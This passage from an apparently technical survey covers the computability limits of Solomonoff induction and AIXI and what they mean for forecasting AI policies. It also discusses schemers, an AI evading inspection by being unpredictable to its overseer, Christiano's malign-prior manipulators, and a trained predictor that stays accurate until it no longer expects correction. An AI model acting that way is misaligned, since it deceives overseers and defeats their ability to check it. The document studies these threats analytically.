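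A version of Putnam's argument shows that exact AIXI is uncomputable on every universal machine. If AIXI's policy were computable, some computable environment would give a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows that policy and 1 forever once it deviates. This environment has some positive weight w in AIXI's prior. As AIXI keeps getting 0, its expected reward from following its own policy falls towards 0 and eventually drops below w. But deviating has an expected reward of at least w, so AIXI would deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

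The last row of the table concerns how to count reward in an environment that might end. Suppose A gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while B gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no more reward. An agent that maximises expected reward should choose A. Under the older, *iterative* definition of value, AIXI considers only the futures that never end, so an agent that knows this environment chooses B. Leike and Hutter prefer a *recursive* definition, which counts all reward and also lowers the agent's place in the hierarchy by one level.

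Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is not limit-computable, but their bounds establish this only for the older definition. Under the newer one, AIXI is Σ₁-hard on some machines, and a Σ₁-hard policy can still be limit-computable. The most important result in practice is that an ε-optimal AIXI is limit-computable. In their earlier paper, Leike and Hutter had argued that an ideal agent must be limit-computable to be a useful guide to practical research. They also showed that ε can shrink to zero over time at any computable rate. But limit-computability only guarantees that the agent's calculation of its next action eventually settles, and an agent that has to act by a deadline can't know whether its calculation has settled by then.

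### Which programs ever take a given action?

Forecasters often want to know something about a whole policy, such as whether an AI would ever transfer money without permission. No algorithm can answer this question for every program on the list, even if every program responds promptly.

To see why, consider an agent built from an arbitrary program Q. At each step n, the agent runs Q for n steps. It transfers the money if Q has halted by then, and otherwise does nothing. The agent always chooses an action, and it transfers money at some point if and only if Q halts. An algorithm that could tell which agents ever transfer money would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible. This is an instance of Rice's theorem, which was also an obstacle to Yampolskiy's search for minds.

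The same limit applies to the probability that a random program ever takes the action. Suppose the environment always returns the same percept, so each program produces only one history. Let W be the total weight of the programs that ever take the action. An algorithm can approach W from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight when that program takes the action. No algorithm can also approach W from above, because the two estimates together would make W computable.

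W resembles the *halting probability*, Ω, which Gregory Chaitin defined as the probability that a program halts if coin flips determine its bits. Someone who knew the first ten binary digits of Ω could determine which programs of up to ten bits halt. They would run all programs in parallel until the total weight of those that had halted reached the number given by those digits. Any programs that halted later would add less than 2^-10 in total. A program of ten bits or fewer would add at least 2^-10 by itself, so any that were still running would never halt.

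W contains similar information. If it takes c extra bits to turn a program Q into the money-transferring agent described above, the first n + c digits of W determine which n-bit programs halt. So no computable limit on the search time is long enough to find W to any desired accuracy.

If a search has found programs with a total weight of 0.001 that transfer the money, the forecaster knows that the prior probability is at least 0.001. Running the other programs for longer can raise this lower bound but can't show that the probability is below 0.01, because a program that has behaved well for a trillion steps might still transfer the money later. The forecaster can exclude some programs by proving that they never will, such as one that prints "do nothing" in an endless loop. But no algorithm can find enough of these proofs to bring the upper bound down to W.

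### Keeping to programs with proofs

Rice's theorem applies to arbitrary programs, but developers can choose which programs to build. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, argue that developers should build AIs whose design guarantees good behaviour, instead of trying to align an arbitrary model afterwards. Developers could construct an infinite list of aligned AIs from a finite set of operations that they have proved to be aligned. Melo and colleagues also propose that every AI be guaranteed to reach a final state after finitely many steps.

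The 2024 preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* illustrates the approach with halting. Each layer of a standard neural network performs a fixed amount of computation, so a network with finitely many layers always produces an output. If its input has L bits, a checker can run the network on all 2^L inputs and pass each output to a "judge", a program that approves or rejects it. Whether the network ever produces an unacceptable output is then decidable.

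But such a check is usually impossible in practice, because a language model with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens has 2^16,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Melo and colleagues suggest running the judge on each output instead, and replacing any output it rejects with one it accepts. This guarantees that every output passes the judge, but someone still has to write a judge that detects harm. A judge that checks outputs one at a time may also approve each step of a harmful plan.

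The guarantee can fail when a model runs in a loop, as it does in an AI agent. Each call to the model halts, but the agent might run forever. For example, the money-transferring agent chooses every action promptly, but nobody can decide in general whether it will ever transfer the money. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter or other mechanism that eventually forces the whole system into a small set of final states that it can't leave. They suggest about 32 states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one.

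They acknowledge that this makes alignment decidable without making an AI aligned. Every real computer has finite memory, so questions about it are already decidable in principle. They don't find this very reassuring, because a machine with a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, and checking it exhaustively would take a much larger machine. They want the number of steps to be small enough to check in practice.

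For developers, proofs are a sensible response to Rice's theorem. A developer who can't prove that a design is safe can discard it and try another. A forecaster can't discard a design that someone else has already built. If the prior includes only programs with proofs of good behaviour, it gives an AI without such a proof a probability of zero, however likely ordinary training is to produce it. (AIXItl's proof search excludes good programs in the same way if it can't verify their ratings.)

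### Neth's dilemma

The universal prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine, and nobody can compute it. Its defenders answer the first problem with the invariance theorem, which ensures that priors based on different machines converge with probability 1 on data from a computable source. They answer the second by pointing out that computable approximations exist. Sterkenburg cites an argument by the philosopher Sven Neth that defenders can't give both answers at once, because the approximations need not converge.

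Suppose one computable forecaster uses Laplace's rule, and another splits its initial weight equally between Laplace's rule and the hypothesis that the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. If the sequence does alternate, Laplace's rule gives the first ten bits a total probability of 1/2,772, while the alternating hypothesis gives them a probability of 1. The second forecaster therefore now gives alternation 2,772 times the weight of Laplace's rule. It puts the probability that the next bit is 1 at about 0.9998, and it becomes more confident as the sequence continues. The first forecaster still puts that probability at 1/2 and keeps returning to 1/2 as more bits arrive.

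Sterkenburg argues that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, given a suitable universal machine and suitable limits, so by his argument both qualify. Putnam argues that every computable predictor in effect rules out some computable sequence. Different predictors can rule out different sequences, and when one of those sequences occurs, they can disagree permanently.

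Defenders could consider only approximations that rule out the same sequences. These would converge, but they would share an assumption about which computable patterns never occur, and the universal prior was meant to avoid such assumptions. A forecaster could instead say that the uncomputable prior represents their real beliefs and that the approximation is only a tool for reporting them. But it is hard to see how a person or a machine could hold beliefs that no physical process in them can compute.

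Even the uncomputable predictor can fail on some sequences, because it converges only with probability 1. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends work by Hutter and Andrej Muchnik on failures that occur even on Martin-Löf random sequences, which no algorithmic test distinguishes from typical output of the true source.

For AI forecasts, the dilemma removes the remaining reason to ignore the choice of machine. Convergence never settled questions about situations that hadn't yet arisen. Computable approximations may not converge even on ordinary behaviour, so forecasters have to defend the one they use.

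### Limits on length and running time

The simplest computable version of the universal prior includes only programs of at most l bits and allows each at most t steps per symbol. A program of n bits within these limits keeps its weight of 2^-n and its loss bound of n bits. Every longer or slower program gets a weight of zero.

The hypotheses lost in this way can be simple. The forecaster's own diagonal sequence comes from a program that contains the forecaster's code and the values of l and t, which might take a few thousand bits. If l is larger than that, the program is short enough to be included but too slow, because it has to run the entire mixture to choose each symbol.

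Exhaustive search is impractical even with a low limit on program length, since there are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits. The shortest description considered earlier for a trained trillion-parameter network is about 80 million bits long, and recovering the network from it requires rerunning the training. A length limit low enough for an exhaustive search therefore excludes the AIs that people most want to forecast.

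### Charging for time

Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity that has no fixed time limit but charges for running time:

Kt(x) = min(p) [ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x)],

where p ranges over the programs that print x, ℓ(p) is the length of p, and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time costs one bit. For example, suppose a 500-bit program prints the first million binary digits of π in 2^40 steps, or about a trillion. Its cost is 540 bits, whereas a program that contains all the digits costs at least a million.

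Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable. Once a search has found a program with a score of 540, any program with a lower score must have fewer than 540 bits and finish in fewer than 2^540 steps. A computer could in principle try all of these possibilities, because there are finitely many. Every finite string has a Kt value, but that value is high if all the string's short programs are extremely slow.

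Jürgen Schmidhuber turned a similar idea into a prior over sequences, the *speed prior*, in 2002. His method runs programs in phases. In phase i, each program of n bits, where n is at most i, gets 2^(i − n) steps, and the phase as a whole has a weight of 2^-i. A program that needs t steps first finishes in about phase n + log₂ t. Adding up its contributions from that phase and all later ones gives it a total weight of roughly

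2^(−2n) / t.

Longer programs are penalized twice, because they get less time and have less weight within each phase. In 2016, Daniel Filan, Leike and Hutter studied this prior and a variant closer to Levin's measure, in which the weight is 2^-n / t.

The variant keeps a weaker form of the loss bound. If a program of n bits produces the record in t steps, the forecaster's total loss is at most n + log₂ t bits. Suppose a 100-bit program takes N² steps to print N symbols. Over a million symbols, the forecaster loses at most 100 + 40 = 140 bits. The bound grows with N, but slowly enough that the average loss per symbol falls towards zero. If the program takes 2^N steps instead, the bound is N + 100 bits, which is no better than the loss from guessing every symbol at even odds.

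Filan, Leike and Hutter showed that Schmidhuber's original speed prior predicts deterministic sequences that a program can compute in polynomial time, but they left open how well it predicts random ones. They proved that their variant also predicts data from random sources, as long as an algorithm can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time. Both priors favour fast programs and are computable, but neither is computable in polynomial time. The upper bound they give on the time needed to compute the variant is doubly exponential.

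Speed priors also help quantify the dispute over whether speed counts against schemers. Carlsmith guessed that a schemer's extra reasoning would take about 0.1% of a network's computation. Under a weight of 2^-n / t, this would lower a schemer's probability by about 0.1%, whereas one extra bit in its program would halve it. Even if scheming doubled the running time, saving one bit on the goal would cancel the penalty. On this prior, Byrnes was right that the effect might be tiny. Training may not penalize time at the same rate, though, since a network with a fixed number of layers has a hard limit on how much it can compute before each output.

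### Context trees

In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built an approximation of AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer. Without being given the rules, it learned from experience to play simple games, including noughts and crosses, a small version of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. Leike and Hutter count it among the "impressive applications" that AIXI has inspired.

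The agent, called MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces environment programs with *context trees*. A context tree predicts the next bit from up to D of the most recent bits. One tree might use only the last bit, while another might use the last three if the last bit was 1 and only the last one otherwise. Each leaf of a tree stands for one context, and the agent estimates the probability of a 1 in that context from how often a 1 has followed it.

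The number of trees grows very fast. There are 458,330 trees of depth five or less and about 10^181 of depth ten or less. The agent can nevertheless average over all of them exactly, because the trees share their parts. For each context s, it calculates

P(s) = ½ · K(s) + ½ · P(0s) · P(1s),

where K(s) is the probability of the bits seen after s if the tree stops at s, and 0s and 1s are the contexts that look one bit further back. At the maximum depth, P(s) is just K(s). Each new bit changes only the contexts that match the recent past, so with a depth of ten the agent updates eleven values instead of 10^181. No comparable shortcut is available for arbitrary programs, whose computations need not have anything in common.

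The mixture weights a tree by 2^-c, where c is the number of its nodes shallower than the maximum depth, so simple trees still count for more. Its excess loss relative to a tree is at most c bits plus the loss from learning the probabilities in the tree's leaves. A tree that always uses the last two bits has a c of 7 and four leaves, so the excess loss over a million bits is at most about 47 bits.

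Computable versions also have to give up AIXI's exhaustive planning. MC-AIXI-CTW instead samples possible futures at random, and takes more samples for actions that have done well so far. For a fixed horizon, its estimates approach the best plan for its own model of the environment as the number of samples grows.

The agent loses every hypothesis in which bits before the last D matter, unless their effect is still visible in those D bits. It can learn that a sequence alternates, but a tree of depth ten can't keep track of when to expect something that happens only every thousandth step. A forecaster that used the same kind of tree to predict an AI's actions would give no weight to a policy that switches at step 500,000, because every tree would have to make the same prediction before and after that step if the recent history looked the same.

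The forecaster's trees can represent a trigger that appears in the last D bits, such as a message that grants access to a bank account. But if the AI has never received such a message, a leaf for that context has no data, and its estimate starts at even odds. Trees that look less far back group the message with other situations that end in the same few bits. The forecast averages these two kinds of estimate, neither of which is based on evidence about what the AI does with money.

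## Whether the prior can include agents as capable as its user

The universal prior includes every program, and therefore every AI that could run on a digital computer, so it doesn't have a context tree's blind spots. But it leaves out AIXI, which is uncomputable. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that AIXI's actions come from a process outside its own hypothesis class. A forecaster who expects advanced AIs to resemble AIXI but uses a prior over computable policies therefore gives AIXI itself a probability of zero.

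### The grain of truth problem

A mixture's log loss is at most −log w higher than that of a hypothesis with weight w. If the true policy has zero weight, this bound is infinite, so it guarantees nothing. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game and update their beliefs about each other's strategies. They proved that such players learn to predict each other if their beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, which roughly means that each player gives positive probability to what the others actually do.

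This condition is hard to meet because each player's strategy depends on their beliefs about the other players, whose strategies depend on their own beliefs. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* describes a small class of strategies that includes the best response of a player whose prior covers that class. Two players choose each day whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and the other player earns 0. Every strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed day, or forever, but switches permanently to defection once either player has defected. A player who is sure that the other will defect from day 10 does best by cooperating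 through day 8 and defecting from day 9, which is also a strategy in the class. But the class has this property only for this game, and it leaves out nearly every other strategy a player might use.

The class of all computable strategies is much larger, but even in a game as simple as matching pennies, it can exclude the strategy of a player who uses a prior over it. Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose Bob has a universal prior over Alice's computable strategies and always plays the opposite of the move he thinks more likely. If Bob's strategy were computable, Alice could use a program that calculates his next move and copies it. That program would have positive weight in Bob's prior, so he would eventually learn to predict its moves and play the opposite. But the program plays the same moves as Bob, so this is a contradiction.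 Bob's strategy is therefore uncomputable, and if Alice has the same kind of prior, she gives it no weight.

### Does the problem affect real AIs?

Every real AI is computable, so the full universal prior would always contain a grain of truth about it, meaning that it would give the AI's actual policy some positive probability. Real forecasters can't use that prior, and the computable versions available to them have a finite form of the grain-of-truth problem, in which the prior may leave out agents as capable as its user.

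A forecaster who averages over all programs of at most 30 bits and 1,000 steps per action needs about two trillion steps for each prediction. An AI that plans with the same mixture needs at least as many, so it exceeds the 1,000-step limit and isn't among the programs considered. Raising the step limit might include this AI, but it would also lengthen the forecaster's calculation, and an AI that matched the new forecaster would again exceed the limit.

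This matters less for weaker AIs, since a forecaster with enough computing power can include them. Even a stronger AI may be predictable most of the time if some program in the class approximates it well. The approximation is most likely to fail when the AI gains from being unpredictable. For instance, an AI that wants to avoid inspection is playing a version of matching pennies against the overseer who chooses what to inspect. Each does better by modelling the other more accurately than the other expects.

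### Reflective oracles

If both players try to predict each other by simulation, Alice's program simulates Bob's, which simulates Alice's, and neither ever finishes. A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions about such programs without running them. Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced it in 2015, and Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein used it the following year to construct the first large class of strategies with a grain of truth. It works like this:

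1. Programs can flip coins and consult the oracle while they run.
2. A question to the oracle specifies a program, its input, an action and a number p. It asks whether the program takes that action on that input with a probability above p.
3. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.
4. If the program might never choose an action, the oracle distributes the missing probability among the possible actions and answers accordingly.

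The program in the question may consult the same oracle. For example, a contrary program could ask the oracle whether it will take action A with a probability above 1/2, then take B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because the program would never take A, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always take A. The only consistent behaviour is for the oracle to answer yes half the time, since the program then takes A with a probability of exactly 1/2, and rule 3 permits a random answer in that case.

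An agent can use the oracle to estimate any other agent's probabilities. The agent asks whether the probability of an action is above 1/2, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions narrow it to a width of about 1/1000.

The agent can also use the oracle to choose its best action. Suppose Alice expects a reward of 0.7 from heads and 0.3 from tails. She writes a program that outputs "heads" with probability ½ + ½ × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.7 and asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2. It is, so she plays heads. If the two moves were equally good, the probability would be exactly 1/2, and the oracle could choose for her at random. In a single round of matching pennies where each player knows the other's program, both must play heads half the time. If Alice favoured heads, Bob's best response would be to play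 tails every time, and Alice would then do better with tails.

No algorithm can list all and only the ordinary programs that always choose an action, but an algorithm can list all programs that use the oracle, and rule 4 turns each of them into a complete policy. A mixture of these policies is also in the class, as is a best response to that mixture. Each player can therefore give positive weight to opponents who reason as it does.

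### What the oracle results establish

The 2016 paper proved its main result for players who don't know which game they are playing. They use *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current weight, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. In any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within a small ε of the best response approaches 1.

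According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth*, whose authors include Leike and Taylor, the earlier paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns Bayesian players who know the game. The new paper solves that problem and shows that these players approach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain much by changing only their own strategy. It also constructs a version of Self-AIXI whose policy is in the class it averages over, as Self-AIXI's convergence theorem requires.

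At least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a strong point in favour of AIXI with a reflective oracle, because nobody has shown that exact AIXI is limit-computable. They also see the agent's unlimited computing power as a serious limitation, because it is unclear how such an agent would treat the possibility of improving itself.

Someone forecasting a real AI would also have to choose an oracle, which is another arbitrary choice on top of the universal machine. The results assume that all the agents share one oracle, but two reflective oracles can give opposite forecasts of the same program without either being wrong. For example, suppose a program queries the oracle with the same question as the contrary program but does what the oracle predicts, taking A if the answer is yes and B if it is no. Either answer would then be correct.

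The oracle mainly shows that equally capable agents can hold consistent beliefs about each other, even when some try to defy predictions. This removes a logical objection to forecasting the behavior of such agents but doesn't provide a practical way to do it.

### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

An agent with an oracle may still treat its own policy as separate from the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this separation by defining a prior over entire universes that include the agent. The agent predicts both its next observation and its own next action, so either can be evidence about the other.

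Under the universal prior, an agent's own choices are evidence about similar agents. The prior gives more weight to universes with similar agents because one piece of code can describe them all. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, and its universe contains one other agent. An unrelated agent might take another 1,000 bits, but an exact copy might take only ten, enough for an instruction to run the same program again. The copy is then 2^990 times as likely as any particular unrelated agent. But there are up to 2^1000 unrelated agents of that length, so copies start with only about a thousandth of the total weight. If the other agent then makes the same choice as the first in 20 situations where an unrelated agent would do so half the time, the odds rise to about a thousand to one in favour of a copy.

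This affects how the agent acts. With the payoffs from the earlier example, suppose the agent expects the other player to make the same choice it does with probability m. Cooperating then earns 3m on average and defecting earns m + 4(1 − m), so cooperation is better if m is above 2/3. Under standard game theory, the agent should defect whatever m is, because its choice doesn't cause the other player's. The paper instead uses *evidential decision theory*, under which the agent should choose the action that would be the best news about the world. It proves that its agents approach a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are.

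The assumption of similarity is realistic for AIs built from the same base model. Similarity also helps a forecaster somewhat without relying on the decision theory, because how one copy behaved in a situation is good evidence of how another would behave in it.

Wyeth and Hutter examine a simpler attempt to put AIXI inside its world, without an oracle. Their *joint AIXI* applies the ordinary universal prior to the whole record of actions and percepts. Its actions are uncomputable, so no hypothesis is guaranteed to predict them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst possible actions.

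They show that joint AIXI can then fail to learn a trivial environment, in which the agent's reward always equals its last action, 0 or 1. For some action sequences, the total probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct rewards shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI always keeps this probability above a fixed positive number, because the environment is one of its hypotheses.

The failure comes from the missing probability in a semimeasure. Joint AIXI keeps giving some probability to the record ending at that point, but it doesn't come to expect the wrong reward. If it rescales its probabilities to add up to one, as Solomonoff wanted, it eventually learns every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether this also works for random environments is an open question. Wyeth and Hutter also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful action sequences, so they haven't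 shown that it fails in practice.

### Can the prior contain too many agents?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped develop reflective oracles, raised the opposite worry in 2016. He argued that the universal prior might be "malign" because some of its short programs contain intelligent beings who try to manipulate whoever uses it.

His argument depends on the prior ignoring running time. A short program can simulate a world for as long as it takes intelligent life to evolve there. The inhabitants might realise that their world has simple laws and therefore has significant weight in a universal prior. If they cared about other worlds, they could look for one where somebody uses the prior to make important decisions. They could then write predictions of that person's observations in a place where a short program would read them. They would predict correctly for years, then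 give a false prediction when it would lead the user to do what they want.

*Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* includes a story about how such beings might discover their position. Their civilisation spreads through its universe, studies fundamental physics, and finds that the laws are extremely simple in one model of computation.

The shortest program can work in an unexpected way. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu (2020) gives the example of a version of Python in which programmers have to type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write most programs would be to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and run it with one clumsy command. Almost every short program would therefore bypass any security feature that the new language adds.

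According to Xu, the program in Christiano's argument needs no extra length to predict correctly and later switch, because it contains only the laws of a world and a place to read its output. The world's inhabitants work out for themselves when to deceive. The switching programs considered earlier had to contain a description of the switch, which made them longer than programs that never switch.

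### Comparing the program lengths

The honest program must specify the laws of the user's world and the location of the sensor, such as a camera, whose output the user wants to predict. The manipulative program must specify the laws of another world, where in that world to read the output (the *channel*), and which of the inhabitants' many targets to use.

The inhabitants save bits because they care only about important decisions. Suppose a sensor could be in any of 2^200 places in the user's world, so an honest program needs 200 bits to identify one. If only one place in 2^50 affects an important decision, the inhabitants have 2^150 targets, and their program needs only 150 bits to choose one. In the table, each world's laws take 500 bits, and all the lengths are invented.

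| | Honest program | Manipulation, cheap channel | Manipulation, costly channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 500 bits | 500 bits | 500 bits |
| Channel | none | 30 bits | 80 bits |
| Choice of sensor | 200 bits | 150 bits | 150 bits |
| Total | 700 bits | 680 bits | 730 bits |
| Odds | | about a million to one for manipulation | about a billion to one for honesty |

If the worlds are equally simple, the manipulators outweigh the honest programs when the channel takes fewer bits than the 50 they save. But an honest program could save the same 50 bits by including a definition of an important decision. The argument therefore also requires that definition to take more bits than the channel, and nobody has measured either length.

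Xu estimates that the manipulators' world could be very simple. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. He allows about 16 bytes on a favourable machine for the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a way to read the output. He considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range for such worlds, and compares this with at least a megabyte of information the user would already have when making an important decision.

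That comparison overstates the manipulators' strength. Their program, like the honest one, must account for the megabyte of observations, so a short description of their world helps only if its inhabitants can reconstruct those observations from few additional bits.

Xu argues that manipulators with different aims may not cancel each other out, because the simplest world could have far more weight than the others and different civilisations may care about different decisions. This is possible, but it would also make the direction of any manipulation hard to predict.

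### Could the manipulators know enough?

In 2024, nostalgebraist objected that the inhabitants of a program can't compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who uses it. They can simulate only people who use a computable substitute, and people who want a practical substitute will probably favour fast programs. The inhabitants' program is extremely slow, because it has to simulate an entire world in which they simulate other people. They may therefore be able to influence the universal prior without understanding it well enough to benefit, and have almost no influence on the practical substitutes they do understand.

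The speed prior shows how large this penalty could be. It gives a program of length n and running time t a weight of 2^-n / t, so if a world takes 10^60 steps to produce its first prediction, the program is penalised as much as if it were about 200 bits longer. An honest program that simulates the user's universe from its beginning is also penalised for its running time. A speed prior would probably favour a third kind of program, which predicts observations quickly from rough regularities and doesn't simulate a universe.

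Critics of this objection replied that manipulation doesn't require an exact simulation. An adviser can influence a government without simulating every official, and a chess program can play well with a crude model of its opponent. Reflective oracles could also represent a world that predicts a predictor whose hypotheses include that world. But if the world's inhabitants try to defy the prediction, a consistent oracle may have to answer at random, as it does for the contrary program. Nobody has worked out the mathematical model needed to tell whether the inhabitants could still send a useful message.

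David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the worry doesn't depend on the universal prior. In his story, humanity is deciding whether to fight a neighbouring alien civilisation or give in to its demands, and asks an honest, superintelligent AI which decision its president will approve of ten years later. The AI reasons that simulating its own observations would take few resources, so there may be millions of simulations for every real decision of this kind. It guesses that most simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's and would reward surrender, so it predicts that the president will approve of giving in.

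Matolcsi thinks the main mistake is asking for probabilities without considering how much is at stake in each case. Suppose the AI is 99.9% sure it is in a simulation, but the decision affects a million times as much if the world is real. The real world then gets a weight of 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, against 0.999 for the simulation, so humanity should act as though the world were real. This reasoning helps someone choose an action, but anyone who asked the AI only what it expected to observe would still get the manipulated answer.

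### Wyeth's partial change of mind

Wyeth was initially sceptical of Christiano's argument. He reasoned that if the universal prior predicts that simulators will interfere, perhaps its users should too, in which case they aren't being manipulated. He partly changed his mind in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (April 2025) because the prior is wrong in a way that its users wouldn't be.

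The user knows that only a computer or a brain could be making the predictions, but the universal prior doesn't include that assumption. Before any data arrives, the inside of a star or a cloud of dust counts as a possible source of observations, so an honest program needs bits to specify a planet with a robot or a person on it. Manipulators can leave out many of these bits because they are interested only in decision makers.

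Wyeth also argues that the saving should be limited. If the manipulators' world reliably produces intelligent life that spreads everywhere, then its laws provide a short description of intelligence. An honest program could include those laws and use them to find the intelligent beings in the user's world. It therefore shouldn't need many more bits to describe intelligence than the manipulative program needs to describe its world.

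He calls the user's world Predictoria and the manipulators' world Adversaria, and lists conditions that both would have to meet:

- Adversaria must have a short program, and intelligent life must evolve there without the program specifying it directly.
- This probably has to happen fairly early, since it may take many bits to specify a very late time at which to read the output.
- The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other worlds and must have enough computing power to simulate them. They may also have to coordinate with manipulators in other worlds.
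- Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple, and its own inhabitants must be able to reason about Adversaria.

The condition about time depends on which moments the manipulators can use. A round number such as 10^100 takes few bits to specify, whereas an arbitrary moment before then takes about 332. Manipulators who can wait for a round number could avoid needing most of those bits.

In a version of the argument by Wei Dai, which Wyeth quotes, Adversaria runs a trillion physical replicas of Predictoria, and each has roughly the same weight as the original. Wyeth denies that a trillion simulations have a trillion times the weight of one. Pointing to one simulation among a trillion takes about 40 more bits, so each would have about a trillionth of the weight, and the manipulators would not increase the total weight by running more simulations.

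Adversaria also loses weight whenever an important decision passes without interference. Wyeth expects this to happen slowly, so the worry could influence a user's forecasts for many years. He concludes the argument isn't obviously flawed, but guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. Matolcsi also thinks the problem probably doesn't matter in the real world, at least in the medium term.

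### Programs that match the record without being the AI

Forecasts of an AI's policy have a related problem even if no manipulators exist. The shortest program that reproduces what an AI has done so far may work nothing like the AI.

The earlier estimate for a trillion-parameter network was 80 million bits, assuming the forecaster has the training data. Suppose the forecaster has also seen the network make a million yes-or-no choices. A program that lists those choices takes about a million bits, so the universal prior makes it about 2^79,000,000 times as likely as the program that describes the network. Programs that capture some of the patterns in the choices are shorter, and so even more likely. Almost all of the forecast therefore comes from programs other than the one that describes the network.

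In a new situation, the forecast depends on what these programs happen to output next, which may have nothing to do with how the network computes its actions. The forecaster would need a record with at least tens of millions of bits of surprising behaviour before the real program could have comparable weight in the forecast.

Programs with opposite goals can also behave identically. One program might choose the best plan for a goal, while another chooses the worst plan for the opposite goal. The second program needs only a few extra bits to reverse both the goal and the choice. Because the two always act alike, they cannot be distinguished by any record of their behaviour. The difference matters if developers later repair the planning procedure, because the second program would then pursue the opposite goal competently.

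If developers train a neural network to make the forecasts, the network could have its own aims. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes how a trained system might predict accurately because this serves some other goal, and stop once it expects that nobody will correct it any more. This system would need only a training process that rewards accurate predictions and a later opportunity to make a false one without being penalised, whereas Christiano's manipulators need another universe and an uncomputable prior.
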